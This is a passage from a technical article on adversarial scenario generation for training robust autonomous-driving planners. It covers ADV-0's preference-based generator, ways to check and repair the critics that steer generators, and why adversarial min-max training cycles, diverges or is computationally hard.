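2. ADV-0 estimates the planner's return against each path.
3. It pairs paths whose estimated returns differ by more than 5 points and which lie more than 2 m apart, and updates the generator with the preference loss.
4. The planner resumes training. For each episode, ADV-0 draws one of 32 new paths, with probability proportional to exp(−Ĵ/β), where Ĵ is the estimated return.

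The software uses a temperature of 0.05 in the loss and 0.1 for the draw in step 4. In a sweep of the draw temperature, values near zero made the planner face the worst path every time, which probably overwhelmed it early in training. At 5.0, the choice was close to random and the adversary rarely exposed a weakness. The best value was 0.1, but it needs to be checked against the scale of the returns before reuse, because at 0.1, lowering the return by one more point makes a path about 22,000 times likelier relative to another.

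### Estimating the return without running the planner

Because running the planner against all 32 paths would be slow, ADV-0 stores the planner's five most recent drives in each scene and overlays each proposed path on them. A geometric formula adds up the planner's progress along the route, with bonuses or penalties for finishing, crashing or leaving the road. The estimate doesn't account for how the planner would react to the new path, though stored drives from recent adversarial episodes include some defensive behaviour.

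*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* checks the estimates against 12,800 full simulations in which the planner could react. Rank correlation measures how well an estimator orders the 32 paths, and pairwise accuracy counts only pairs whose true returns differ by more than 5 points.

| Estimator | Rank correlation | Pairwise accuracy | Finds the worst of 32 paths |
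| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return from the same or most similar past scenario | 0.64 | 0.73 | 44% |
| Learned reward model | 0.71 | 0.76 | 51% |
| Geometric formula | 0.77 | 0.80 | 61% |

The formula placed the truly worst path among its top four choices 84% of the time. The planner's average return was 29.9 against the path the formula ranked worst, 27.6 against the truly worst path, and 43.2 against a path drawn at random. Using perfect rankings from the simulator would have lowered the final planner's crash rate only from 24.0% to 23.7%. A formula that counted only collisions raised the crash rate to 27.0%.

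The choice of objective also changed the kind of failure. Attacks chosen only for collisions caused crashes in 57% of runs and other failures in 8%. Attacks chosen by estimated return caused crashes in 51% and other failures in 21%, including the planner stalling at an intersection. Targeting the return can uncover failures that KING's distance cost would miss.

### What updating the generator adds

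In attacks on a driver trained by reinforcement learning, ordinary samples from the traffic model caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes. Choosing the worst of 32 paths raised this to 36.3%, and updating the generator raised it to 40.7%. Most of the increase came from selection, which needs no generator training. But the updates also shifted the attacks towards rare types of traffic, whose share rose from 14% to 25%.

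KING caused collisions in 21.3% of scenes in this comparison, not much above the 16.8% with unmodified recordings. The test may have disadvantaged KING, because each method had to generate a fixed path from one earlier drive, whereas KING normally simulates the planner again at every iteration.

The next question is whether the planner learns anything that carries over to other adversaries. The paper trained planners on 400 recorded scenes and tested them on 100 others, both as recorded and with attacks from four generators. CAT, one of these, picks the path most likely to cause a collision from a fixed traffic model. The hand-written generator bends a car's path to intercept the planner. Crash rates, averaged over six reinforcement-learning algorithms with five runs each, were:

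| Planner trained with | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Hand-written attacks | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| ADV-0, generator not updated | 16.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 25.8% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 27.9% |
| Hand-written attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
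| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% | 32.0% |

ADV-0 had the lowest crash rate in every column, including against attacks it had never trained on. But updating the generator lowered the mean crash rate by only 1.8 points, and more than half of that came from one algorithm, TD3, whose rate fell from 31.4% to 25.5%. The improvement was less than one point with GRPO and PPO, both standard policy-gradient methods. Return improved more consistently, rising for all six algorithms and from 42.7 to 46.1 on average.

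A smaller test crosses ADV-0's planners and generators with and without updates. Average returns were:

| Planner | Against the fixed generator | Against the updated generator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with the fixed generator | 41.0 | 39.0 |
| Trained with the updated generator | 44.6 | 43.5 |

The updated generator was harder for both planners, but the planner that had trained with it lost less.

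A comparison of ways to train the generator, using TD3, gives stronger evidence for continual updates. When the generator learned from one fixed set of preferences, collected against the initial planner, the final planner crashed in 37.8% of scenarios, compared with 34.4% after training on recorded traffic alone. Fresh preferences lowered the crash rate to 25.5%. A policy-gradient generator with the same limit on its distance from ordinary traffic reached 29.1%, so score-function training can work from a pretrained model. The policy-gradient version also trained an extra network to imitate recorded traffic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference loss. TD3 also gained the most from ADV-0's updates, so the differences may be smaller with other algorithms.

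Training with ADV-0 also helped in dangerous situations taken from real recordings. When the surrounding cars could react, planners trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of these episodes, compared with 83% for planners trained with CAT and 90% for those trained on recorded traffic.

### Fine-tuning existing planners

ADV-0 can also fine-tune planners that output a path for a separate controller to follow. The paper tests this on two planners already trained by imitation. PlanTF scores several candidate paths, while SMART builds a path one piece at a time. Both replan every second, so it would be hard to tell from an episode's outcome which plan was at fault. The training procedure instead scores every candidate path over the next two seconds and makes the better ones more probable.

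| Planner | Crash rate before | Crash rate after | Return before | Return after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PlanTF | 35.7% | 26.3% | 35.9 | 42.0 |
| SMART | 39.6% | 30.5% | 32.7 | 37.9 |

These are averages over the same five kinds of traffic. In recorded traffic alone, the improvement was much smaller, from 22.0% to 19.9% for PlanTF and from 25.5% to 23.0% for SMART. Both planners also kept less closely to the target speed, which the paper interprets as more cautious driving. The comparison doesn't include a planner fine-tuned in the same way on recorded traffic, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the adversary. Some of it may have come from the extra training alone, since in KING's experiments, extra training on ordinary traffic removed over 40% of the collisions in the held-out scenarios.

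### The convergence theorem and the algorithm

The ADV-0 paper proves that an idealised version of the method converges to a unique Nash equilibrium. Each round of exact updates multiplies the largest error in the estimated values by at most the discount factor γ. The proof assumes that the adversary finds its exact best response and that the planner then improves exactly. In practice, both are neural networks trained for a limited number of gradient steps, and the adversary has only 32 candidates, whose returns are estimated. The theorem also includes the KL term in the planner's objective, while the algorithm trains the planner on the driving reward alone.

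The theorem's adversary can also choose a new distribution over paths at every step, after seeing the planner's action, whereas ADV-0 fixes one path before the episode. The preference loss recovers p* only if the labels are suitably random, so that the path with the higher estimated return is sometimes preferred when the two returns are close. ADV-0 always labels the path with the lower estimated return as preferred, so the loss can keep falling as the generator moves beyond p*. The theorem is a reason to try this objective, but it doesn't guarantee that a real training run will converge.

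Another theorem bounds how much worse the planner could do in real traffic than against the generator. With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 140 times the largest possible value, multiplied by the square root of the KL divergence. The paper reports a divergence of 0.27 after two million steps, which makes the bound roughly 73 times the largest possible value, far too loose to be useful.

ADV-0 takes modestly longer to train than the alternatives. A million training steps took 5.9 hours on two GPUs, compared with 4.5 hours without generator updates and 4.0 hours for CAT.

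### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on what the designer can differentiate and how much each simulation costs:

| Method | What it requires | Main weakness | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned critic | Stored episodes from many scenarios, each with its parameters | The generator can exploit the critic's errors | Continuous parameters and a slow simulator, where old data is valuable |
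| Score-function gradient | Returns from new episodes | Noise grows with the number of parameters | A few parameters, or discrete choices, in a fast simulator |
| Simplified simulator | A differentiable motion model and a hand-written cost | It finds only the failures that the cost describes | Searching for collisions with other vehicles |
| Fully differentiable robot | Derivatives of the renderer, planner and controller | It can explore only scenes that the renderer can draw | Camera-guided robots with a differentiable controller |
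| Copy of the planner's head | The planner's weights and exact maps of training scenes | It misses some of the real planner's failures | Camera-based planners with expensive rendering |
| Preference ranking | A pretrained generator and a reliable way to rank its proposals | It can rank only what the generator already proposes | Realistic traffic paths in a continuing game |

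## Checking that the critic is right where the generator looks

A generator that follows a critic lowers the predicted return, which is the true return plus the critic's error:

$$\hat J(\omega) = J(\omega) + e(\omega).$$

The critic's prediction can be low because the planner does badly in the scenario or because the critic underestimates how well the planner does. Training the generator to minimise the prediction favours both kinds of scenario, so a critic that is accurate on average can be badly wrong about the scenarios the generator proposes.

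Suppose that all scenarios are equally hard and that the critic's errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation s. A wider search then finds only larger errors. The lowest of 10 predictions is on average 1.54s too low, the lowest of 100 is 2.51s too low, and the lowest of 1,000 is 3.24s too low.

The critic's error does less damage when the scenarios' true returns differ. If those returns also vary normally, with standard deviation σ, the error accounts for a share s²/(σ² + s²) of the gap between the lowest prediction and the average. That share is half when σ = s and a fifth when σ = 2s. In the second case, the chosen scenario is on average 89% as far below the mean as the truly hardest one. The planner's progress on hard scenarios tends to shrink σ, so a critic of constant accuracy may become less reliable at finding hard scenarios as training goes on.

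A gradient search can also leave the region that the data cover. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, which is about searching for good designs using only a fixed set of past results. One task was to choose 60 numbers that describe the body of a four-legged robot. The researchers trained a network to predict each design's score, then followed its gradient towards higher predicted scores. The best of the 128 resulting designs scored 0.293, while the best robot already in the data scored 0.565. The same method did improve on the data when the task was to design superconductors.

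Four faults can mislead a generator in this way: missing data, predictions that describe an earlier planner, wrong slopes and false minima.

### Scenarios with no training data

Little constrains a network's predictions far from its training data. One test is to run the simulator on some of the generator's proposals and check whether the critic's error grows with distance to the nearest stored scenario. In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the worst 60% of points from a two-variable test function. With all three training methods, the networks ranked points less reliably the farther those points were from the training data. The paper calls this an intrinsic limit, but its theorem gives an upper bound on the error, which allows the error to grow but doesn't prove that it must.

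Comparing several critics trained from different random starts takes less compute, and it can reveal where data are scarce because the critics tend to disagree there. But critics trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. In the robot-design task, using the lowest prediction of an ensemble raised the score only to 0.479, below the best robot in the data.

Trabucco and colleagues' repair is to make the model deliberately pessimistic about designs that the search is likely to reach. Their search looks for high scores, so a generator that looks for low returns needs the opposite sign. With R for the observed return, its critic would minimise

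$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{stored}}\big[(\hat J(\omega)-R)^2\big] + \alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{stored}}[\hat J(\omega)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{found}}[\hat J(\omega)]\big).$$

The "found" scenarios are those that gradient descent reaches from stored ones. The second term raises predictions there and lowers them on stored scenarios, so the generator moves to an unfamiliar scenario only if it looks clearly bad. If α is too large, the generator never leaves the stored scenarios. Trabucco and colleagues therefore adjust α during training to limit the difference between the two averages, and they use the same number of gradient steps in training as in the final search. Their method was the only one in their comparison to beat the best training example on all seven tasks.

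When the planner and generator share a critic, the planner raises its prediction while the generator lowers it. The optimism this repair adds therefore restrains the generator but can mislead the planner. A separate critic for the generator, such as ADD's, avoids this conflict. TD3 uses the lower of two predictions, which biases the critic toward pessimism. This protects the planner from optimistic errors, but it may make unfamiliar scenarios look harder than they are and so lead the generator to produce them.

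Later work has questioned the squared error in the loss. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained five kinds of model, with eight random starts each, and tested them on good designs kept out of the training data. On another robot-design task, the quality of the final design had a rank correlation of 0.23 with low squared error and 0.64 with a measure of how well the model picked out the best designs. On a DNA-design task, the figures were −0.24 and 0.52. Tan and colleagues therefore train the model to put designs in the right order. Lyu and colleagues refine this by focusing on comparisons between the best fifth of the data and the rest. In their tests on five design tasks, their method had the best average rank of seven recent methods.

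These methods assume that nobody can collect more data. Someone training a planner usually has a simulator, and can run the scenarios that the critic rates worst and add the results to the critic's training data. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) tests this with DSAGE, which searches for varied scenarios for a fixed planner. In each round, DSAGE uses a predictor to search for scenarios, runs a selection of them in the simulator, and trains the predictor on the outcomes. The search makes about 1.5 million predictions in 90 seconds, while running the planner in a single maze takes 3.5 seconds on average.

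DSAGE sorts mazes into a grid by number of walls and length of the planner's path. Only 0.06% of the mazes the search found belonged in the cell the predictor had assigned them, and the average miss was 54 cells. Yet DSAGE filled as much of the grid with about 34,000 maze evaluations as the same search without a predictor did with 100,000. Repeatedly correcting the predictor explains much of this improvement. In a simpler version of the method, six or seven large rounds filled about 11,700 cells, and training the predictor for far longer in each round raised this only to 12,600. About 220 small rounds filled 14,200 cells with the same number of evaluations. Chung and colleagues cite DSAGE as a model for ADD's environment critic.

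### Predictions for an earlier planner

A critic's predictions can become wrong when the planner changes. In the driving game, a critic trained while the planner drove at 20 m/s predicts a crash for the 20 m cut-in. If the planner slows to 10 m/s, the planner's true return there rises to 0.5, the highest that any of the three speeds can achieve. Until the critic is updated, the generator may keep proposing this cut-in even though the planner can no longer improve its return there.

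Rerunning stored scenarios with the current planner gives new returns to compare with the old ones. If the critic's predictions are closer to the old returns, the critic is out of date. Discarding old returns helps, but leaves the critic with less data.

Li, Amir and Prorok (2025) propose another repair in *Scaling Multi-Agent Environment Co-Design with Diffusion Models*, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Their system, DiCoDe, designs warehouses and wind farms together with the policies that operate in them. As in ADD, an environment critic steers a diffusion model. ADD's critic learns from the returns of past episodes, while DiCoDe's learns from the planner's own critic, V:

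$$\text{loss} = \sum_{\omega}\big(\hat J(\omega)-\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V(s_0)]\big)^2.$$

The sum runs over recent scenarios, and s₀ is a starting state in scenario ω. Copying from one network to another in this way is called distillation. Li and colleagues give three reasons for it. The planner's critic learns from every step of an episode, whereas a return is one number per episode. The critic also trains alongside the planner, so it keeps up with the planner's changes, and it averages out luck within an episode.

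In a warehouse with 50 shelves, where robots carry boxes to goals in the corners, DiCoDe delivered 12.1 boxes per episode, compared with 10.9 when the environment critic learned from past returns. Each figure is an average over nine training runs. The benefit was smaller on wind farms. There was no difference with two or four turbines, and with eight the scores were 370 and 360, with overlapping error ranges.

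Li and colleagues also compared the training targets. The lowest targets from past returns stayed below zero until about step 800, because they reflected earlier policies, while the lowest distilled targets began to rise sooner. The distilled targets also covered a narrower range, which Li and colleagues attribute to the removal of luck, but a critic that misses real differences between scenarios would also narrow the range.

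In DiCoDe, the generator and planner are both trained to raise the return. The method for keeping the critic current should carry over to an adversarial game, because the critic estimates J(θ, ω) and the generator can be trained to either raise or lower that estimate. A stale critic is probably a bigger problem in the adversarial case. A good warehouse layout tends to remain good as the robots improve, but an adversarially trained planner improves most on the scenarios that the generator proposes, so the critic's old predictions go wrong first on those scenarios. Li and colleagues didn't test an adversary, so DiCoDe's performance gains are not evidence for the adversarial case.

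Distillation also copies the errors in the planner's critic, so data from unfamiliar scenarios is still needed. It also works only if the scenario can be identified from the starting state. A warehouse layout is visible at once, but a robot's mass may not be. If it isn't, the planner's critic must take the scenario as an input, as M2TD3's does, and the generator can then use that critic directly. A distilled average isn't enough for a generator that needs ADD's regret estimate, because that estimate also depends on the best returns in each scenario.

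### Accurate values, wrong slopes

A generator that follows a gradient uses the critic's slope, which can be badly wrong even when the critic's values are nearly right. Suppose the smooth critic of the driving game has an added ripple with an amplitude of 0.01 that repeats every 20 cm. The ripple changes each prediction by at most 0.01, but its slope reaches 0.31 per metre, while the critic's original slope at 12 m is 0.18 per metre. As a result, the combined slope has the wrong sign at about 30% of distances around 12 m.

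D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020) study the same problem for planners in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* They prove that the error in the planner's gradient is at most a constant times the average error in the critic's slope with respect to the action. For a generator that acts once per episode, the chain rule gives a similar bound:

$$\lVert\nabla_\psi J-\nabla_\psi\hat J\rVert \;\le\; L\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\omega J(\theta,\omega)-\nabla_\omega\hat J(\omega)\rVert,$$

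where L is the most that a small change in the generator's weights can move the scenario, per unit of change. The size of the critic's error in value doesn't appear.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski measured the slope error on a simulated pendulum, where they could differentiate the simulator exactly. With the planner fixed, a critic trained in the usual way, on the temporal-difference error, completely failed to learn the true slope. They find it surprising that planners trained with such critics often learn reasonable behaviour anyway.

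Their repair, MAGE, also trains the critic on the slope of the temporal-difference error δ:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert\nabla_a\,\delta\rVert + \lambda\,|\delta|.$$

Computing this slope requires a differentiable model of how actions change the next state, so MAGE learns one from data. Training on the slope alone got stuck in useless solutions, so MAGE keeps the second term. On the pendulum, the critic's slope became steadily more accurate. In standard robot simulations, MAGE learned at least as fast as all three comparison methods during the first 100,000 steps, but it took about twice as long to train as a similar method without the slope term. D'Oro and Jaśkowski tested slopes with respect to actions only, but a generator would need slopes with respect to the scenario, and the learned model would have to take the scenario as an input.

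*Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a planner may exploit large false gradients in its critic, and proposes regularising training against them. For design problems, Match-OPT trains a model to match gradients as well as values. It came third of the seven methods on two of Lyu and colleagues' five tasks, but on average it did worse than both ranking methods, so matching gradients may not be the best use of a fixed data set.

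Without a differentiable simulator, one can still test the critic's slope by moving a scenario a little in each direction and comparing the returns. If the scenario has many parameters, moving it along the critic's gradient is enough, since the generator would move it that way.

### False minima

A critic's predictions can also dip where the true return doesn't. Suppose the critic for a planner at 10 m/s has such a dip at a cut-in distance of 30 m. A generator that starts at 50 m may stop at 30 m because the slope at the bottom of the dip is zero, even though the planner's true return there is still 0.5.

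One can test the critic by starting the search from several scenarios, then running the simulator at each end point and at a few points around it. At a real minimum, the surrounding points have higher returns. Keeping several candidates, as M2TD3 does, is one repair. Adding the simulated returns to the critic's training data removes the false minima that the test found.

Smoothing the critic across scenarios, as Tanabe and colleagues do, can remove narrow dips. But Trabucco and colleagues point out that smoothing may not help when the true function isn't smooth. In the driving game, too much smoothing would blur the jump at the stopping distance, which the generator needs to find.

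### A routine check

One batch of simulator runs is enough to test the critic's rank order and error size, but testing its slope requires a second batch. The numbers below are starting points, not established standards.

1. **Run the simulator.** Freeze the planner and the critic. Draw 40 scenarios from the generator and 40 at random, and run 20 episodes in each. Discount the returns in the same way as the critic does.
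2. **Compare rank order.** Within each group, calculate the rank correlation between predicted and average returns, and count how many of the ten lowest predictions are among the ten lowest returns. Then split each scenario's episodes into two halves and correlate the halves' averages. If they disagree as well, the cause may be noise in the returns.
3. **Compare error size.** Subtract the average return from the prediction. Selection alone makes the generator's scenarios look too hard. If errors in the random group have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the generator picks the lowest of 32 predictions, selection can explain a gap of up to about 0.21. A larger gap suggests that the critic is less accurate where the generator looks.
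4. **Compare the sign of the slope.** Take 20 of the generator's scenarios and move each one both ways along the critic's gradient, about as far as a typical generator update. Run both versions with the same random seeds, and check whether the return is lower on the side that the critic predicts. A critic with no information would be right in 15 or more of 20 cases only about 2% of the time. If the two returns are equal, as they often are in the driving game, use a larger step.

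The slope test usually takes the most simulation. If single returns have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the two versions' mean returns differ by 0.2, it takes about 50 episodes of each version to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.1. Running both versions with the same seeds often reduces the number of episodes needed.

How the generator uses the critic determines which result matters most. A generator that picks from a list of samples only needs the critic to rank them correctly. Tan and colleagues prove that a model with a perfect ordering has the same best design as the true function, however wrong its values are. A perfect ordering also gives every slope the right sign. But a good ordering of 40 scattered scenarios doesn't guarantee the right signs between close neighbours, so a generator that follows a gradient needs the fourth step. Error size matters most when the reward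 subtracts one prediction from another, as many regret estimates do.

After scoring the critic, add the episodes to its training data and draw new scenarios for the next check.

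## Why the two networks cycle or diverge

Even with a perfectly accurate critic, the generator and the planner may never settle. In the driving game, suppose that the generator's reward is regret, that both players can compute it exactly, and that they take turns switching to their best response. From a planner at 20 m/s, the moves are:

| Who moves | Planner's speed | Cut-in | Regret after the move |
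| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator | 20 m/s | 20 m | 1.5 |
| Planner | 10 m/s | 20 m | 0 |
| Generator | 10 m/s | 8 m | 1.25 |
| Planner | 5 m/s | 8 m | 0 |
| Generator | 5 m/s | 50 m | 0.75 |
| Planner | 20 m/s | 50 m | 0 |

The sixth move restores the starting speed, and the cycle repeats. Each change of speed fixes one fault and introduces another. At 10 m/s the planner no longer hits the car at 20 m, but it would hit one at 8 m. At 5 m/s it avoids both, but it is far too slow when the other car is 50 m away. A log that recorded regret only after the planner's moves would contain only zeros.

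No pair of single choices is stable. If the planner commits first, it can't get its worst regret below 0.75, and if the generator commits first, the planner can always reply with a regret of 0. But the game is finite, so it does have an equilibrium if the players can randomise, as *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) explains. To find it, choose probabilities for the three speeds that give the generator the same average regret from each cut-in:

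$$1.25\,(p_{10}+p_{20}) \;=\; 0.25\,p_5+1.5\,p_{20} \;=\; 0.75\,p_5+0.5\,p_{10}.$$

Since the probabilities sum to 1, the solution is 5 m/s with probability 7/12, 10 m/s with probability 1/6 and 20 m/s with probability 1/4. The average regret is then 25/48, or about 0.52. The same calculation for the generator gives 2 m with probability 0, 8 m with probability 1/6, 20 m with probability 5/24 and 50 m with probability 5/8.

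| Planner's strategy | Regret at 8 m | Regret at 20 m | Regret at 50 m | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 5 m/s | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Each speed a third of the time | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Equilibrium mix | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The second row is the average of the planners that the cycle visits. It does worse than always driving at 5 m/s, so averaging over a best-response cycle doesn't recover the equilibrium. The equilibrium mix crashes in five out of twelve 8 m cut-ins, so a designer who cares mainly about crashes might still prefer 5 m/s. The choice also depends on the network, since the planner must output probabilities over speeds, rather than always a single speed, to represent the mix.

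### Small steps on a game without curvature

Small gradient steps can also cycle, even though they avoid the large jumps of best responses. When both players randomise, the average regret is linear in each player's probabilities, so there is no curvature in either player's own direction to pull it back towards the mixed equilibrium. The simplest game of this kind is f(x, y) = xy, where the planner chooses x to raise f and the generator chooses y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0.

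The slope of f is y in the planner's direction and x in the generator's. If both players take a step of size η at the same time, the update is

$$\begin{pmatrix}x'\\ y'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&\eta\\ -\eta&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\ y\end{pmatrix},$$

and the squared distance from the solution becomes

$$(x+\eta y)^2+(y-\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Every step is at right angles to the line from the solution to the current point, so the pair ends up slightly further from the solution. With η = 0.1, the distance grows about 1.6-fold in 100 steps. A smaller learning rate slows this growth but doesn't stop it. At η = 0.1, one lap around the solution takes 63 steps and leaves the pair 37% further away. At η = 0.01, a lap takes about 630 steps and adds 3%.

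Now let the players alternate, so that the generator responds to the planner's new position. Its update becomes y′ = y − η(x + ηy), and the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&\eta\\ -\eta&1-\eta^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant of the alternating update is exactly 1. For any η between 0 and 2, the eigenvalues are complex numbers of magnitude 1, so the pair circles the solution without spiraling in or out. Substitution shows that x² + ηxy + y² stays constant from step to step, which keeps the pair on an ellipse. At η = 0.1, its distance from the solution varies by only about 5%. Alternation therefore prevents divergence but does not make the pair converge.

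### When best responses diverge and small steps converge

Adding curvature makes the solution attractive to small steps, though not necessarily to large ones. Tanabe and colleagues use the example

$$f(x,y)=y^2-x^2+\alpha xy,$$

in which the planner again raises f through x and the generator lowers it through y. This function is concave in x and convex in y, so the theory guarantees a saddle point, which is at zero. The planner's best response to y is x = (α/2)y, and the generator's best response to x is y = −(α/2)x. One full round therefore multiplies y by −α²/4. For α = 3 the factor is −2.25, and after ten rounds y is more than 3,000 times as large as at the start. Best responses diverge whenever α exceeds 2.

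Simultaneous gradient steps give

$$\begin{pmatrix}x'\\ y'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1-2\eta&\alpha\eta\\ -\alpha\eta&1-2\eta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\ y\end{pmatrix}.$$

This multiplies the squared distance by (1 − 2η)² + α²η². With α = 3 and η = 0.1 the factor is 0.73, so the distance shrinks by about 15% at each step. The pair converges for any η below 4/(4 + α²), which is about 0.31 here, and overshoots when η is larger.

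RARL's training phases fall between these extremes. In this example, k gradient steps with step size 0.1 move a player a fraction 1 − 0.8^k of the way to its best response. With α = 3, alternating training converges if each phase has at most seven steps and diverges if each has eight or more. Training each player longer before switching can therefore make a stable run unstable. Tanabe and colleagues mention stopping each phase early as a simple but incomplete remedy.

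### Missing equilibria and false limits

The quadratic example has a guaranteed saddle point only because of its shape, a shape that games between neural networks generally lack. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) criticises the theory behind Dennis and colleagues' PAIRED for this reason. Dennis and colleagues analyse a game in which the planner picks from a finite list of deterministic policies, where von Neumann's theorem applies, but their software adjusts the weights of a network that outputs probabilities. Monette and colleagues' method avoids part of the difficulty by making the generator's side of the problem well behaved.

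Sometimes the two networks have no equilibrium to reach. In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020), Farnia and Ozdaglar study GANs whose generator can't reproduce the data exactly. They prove that some have no Nash equilibrium, and that one version with a quadratic discriminator doesn't even have a local one. An equilibrium does exist if the generator can reproduce the data, and in some games even when it can't. Restricting a network can also remove an equilibrium in scenario training, as limiting the planner to one speed does in the driving game. But a GAN designer knows that the ideal generator would match the data, while scenario training has no such reference point.

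Training can also converge to a point that isn't an equilibrium. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (2022) cites a result by Daskalakis and Panageas that the limits of gradient methods typically include the Nash equilibria. They can also include other points, and Berard and colleagues observed GANs that seemed to converge to such points while still producing good results. Such results are less reassuring when training a planner, which must also handle scenarios the generator no longer produces.

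A small example makes the danger concrete. Let the planner raise, and the generator lower,

$$f(x,y)=-3x^2+4xy-y^2.$$

Both slopes are zero at x = y = 0, and simultaneous steps of 0.1 converge there because both eigenvalues of the update matrix are 0.8. But with x = 0 the function is −y², so any other value of y would lower the planner's return. The generator has therefore converged to the easiest scenario for this planner.

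The pair stays at zero during training only because the planner keeps adapting. If the generator moves to y = 1, the planner's gradient pulls x towards its best response of 2/3, and the generator can then do better by moving back. The point (0, 0) is the solution of the game in which the generator commits first. This is the wrong order for a planner that engineers will freeze and deploy, because a frozen planner has committed first. Once x is fixed at zero, a real environment with y = 1 gives a return of −1, which was not visible in the converged training run.

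### How hard it is to find even a local solution

A more modest goal is a point where neither player can gain much by following its own slope. For a chosen accuracy ε, this means

$$\nabla_\theta J\cdot(\theta'-\theta)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad -\nabla_\psi J\cdot(\psi'-\psi)\le\varepsilon$$

for every permitted θ′ and ψ′. The false limit above meets this standard exactly, so the standard is low. If J is smooth and both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets, such points always exist. The difficulty is finding one.

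Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis gave the first hardness results in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020). They proved that deciding whether a min-max point exists, even an approximate one, is NP-hard. Approximate local solutions do exist if the required accuracy isn't too fine, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems. In its model problem, the task is to start from one end of a path, in a collection of paths too large to write out, and find another end. Another end must exist, but no known method always finds one in a reasonable time.

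The proof relied on constraints that let one player's choice limit the other's. Scenario training usually has separate limits, such as a range of masses for the generator and a range of weights for the planner. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) prove that the problem is PPAD-hard even with separate limits, where each variable simply lies between 0 and 1. They also connect the result to cycling. Ordinary gradient descent with small steps cannot cycle because it keeps lowering the loss, but gradient descent-ascent can, because in general there is no quantity that it keeps lowering.

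PPAD-hardness rules out fast algorithms only if PPAD problems really are hard, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption for algorithms that learn about J only by evaluating it and its gradient. If each player has d variables and the required accuracy ε shrinks as a suitable power of 1/d, any such algorithm needs a number of evaluations exponential in some power of d in the worst case. Using second derivatives, or derivatives of any fixed higher order, doesn't help. Minimising a single smooth function to accuracy ε takes at most a number of evaluations proportional to 1/ε², even if the function isn't convex. The two-player problem is also tractable if J is convex in the generator's parameters, however it depends on the planner's. Bernasconi and colleagues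 leave open whether a fixed, coarse accuracy is achievable in polynomial time.

Min-max optimization can be difficult even in low dimension. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) study games in which each player controls one number between 0 and 1. They prove that any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε evaluations to reach accuracy ε in the worst case, so a hundredfold improvement in accuracy raises this minimum tenfold. This is still feasible for two numbers, but it rules out methods that, like bisection, gain each decimal place with a fixed number of evaluations. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026), Kalavasis and colleagues report that the problem is PPAD-hard even for quadratic objectives, provided that the number of variables can grow.

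These theorems all concern the worst case. Bernasconi and Castiglioni's proof, for example, uses functions built to encode logic circuits, which have little in common with a driving simulator. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that training will find a local solution efficiently, but they don't imply failure in any particular game. Even finding the generator's exact best response is NP-hard in general, as Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021) note in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, so in practice the planner faces whatever a limited search finds.

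### RARL on a linear system

Instability can appear even in a game with none of these complications. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) applies RARL to linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard setting in robust control. The cost is neither convex in the planner's parameters nor concave in the adversary's. Yet under standard conditions, every point where both players' gradients are zero is a Nash equilibrium, so training can't converge to a point that isn't one.

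Their main example has a single state s, which the planner tries to keep near zero with a control u while the adversary applies a disturbance w:

$$s_{t+1}=2.7\,s_t-0.45\,u_t-0.15\,w_t.$$

The planner pays s² + u² − 2.07w² at each step and tries to lower the total, while the adversary tries to raise it. The last term is the price that the adversary pays for pushing. Each player's policy is a single number, with u = −Ks and w = −Ls, so that

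$$s_{t+1}=(2.7+0.45K+0.15L)\,s_t.$$

The system is stable if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. Without control, the state would grow 2.7-fold at every step. The equilibrium is K = −5.50 and L = 0.88.

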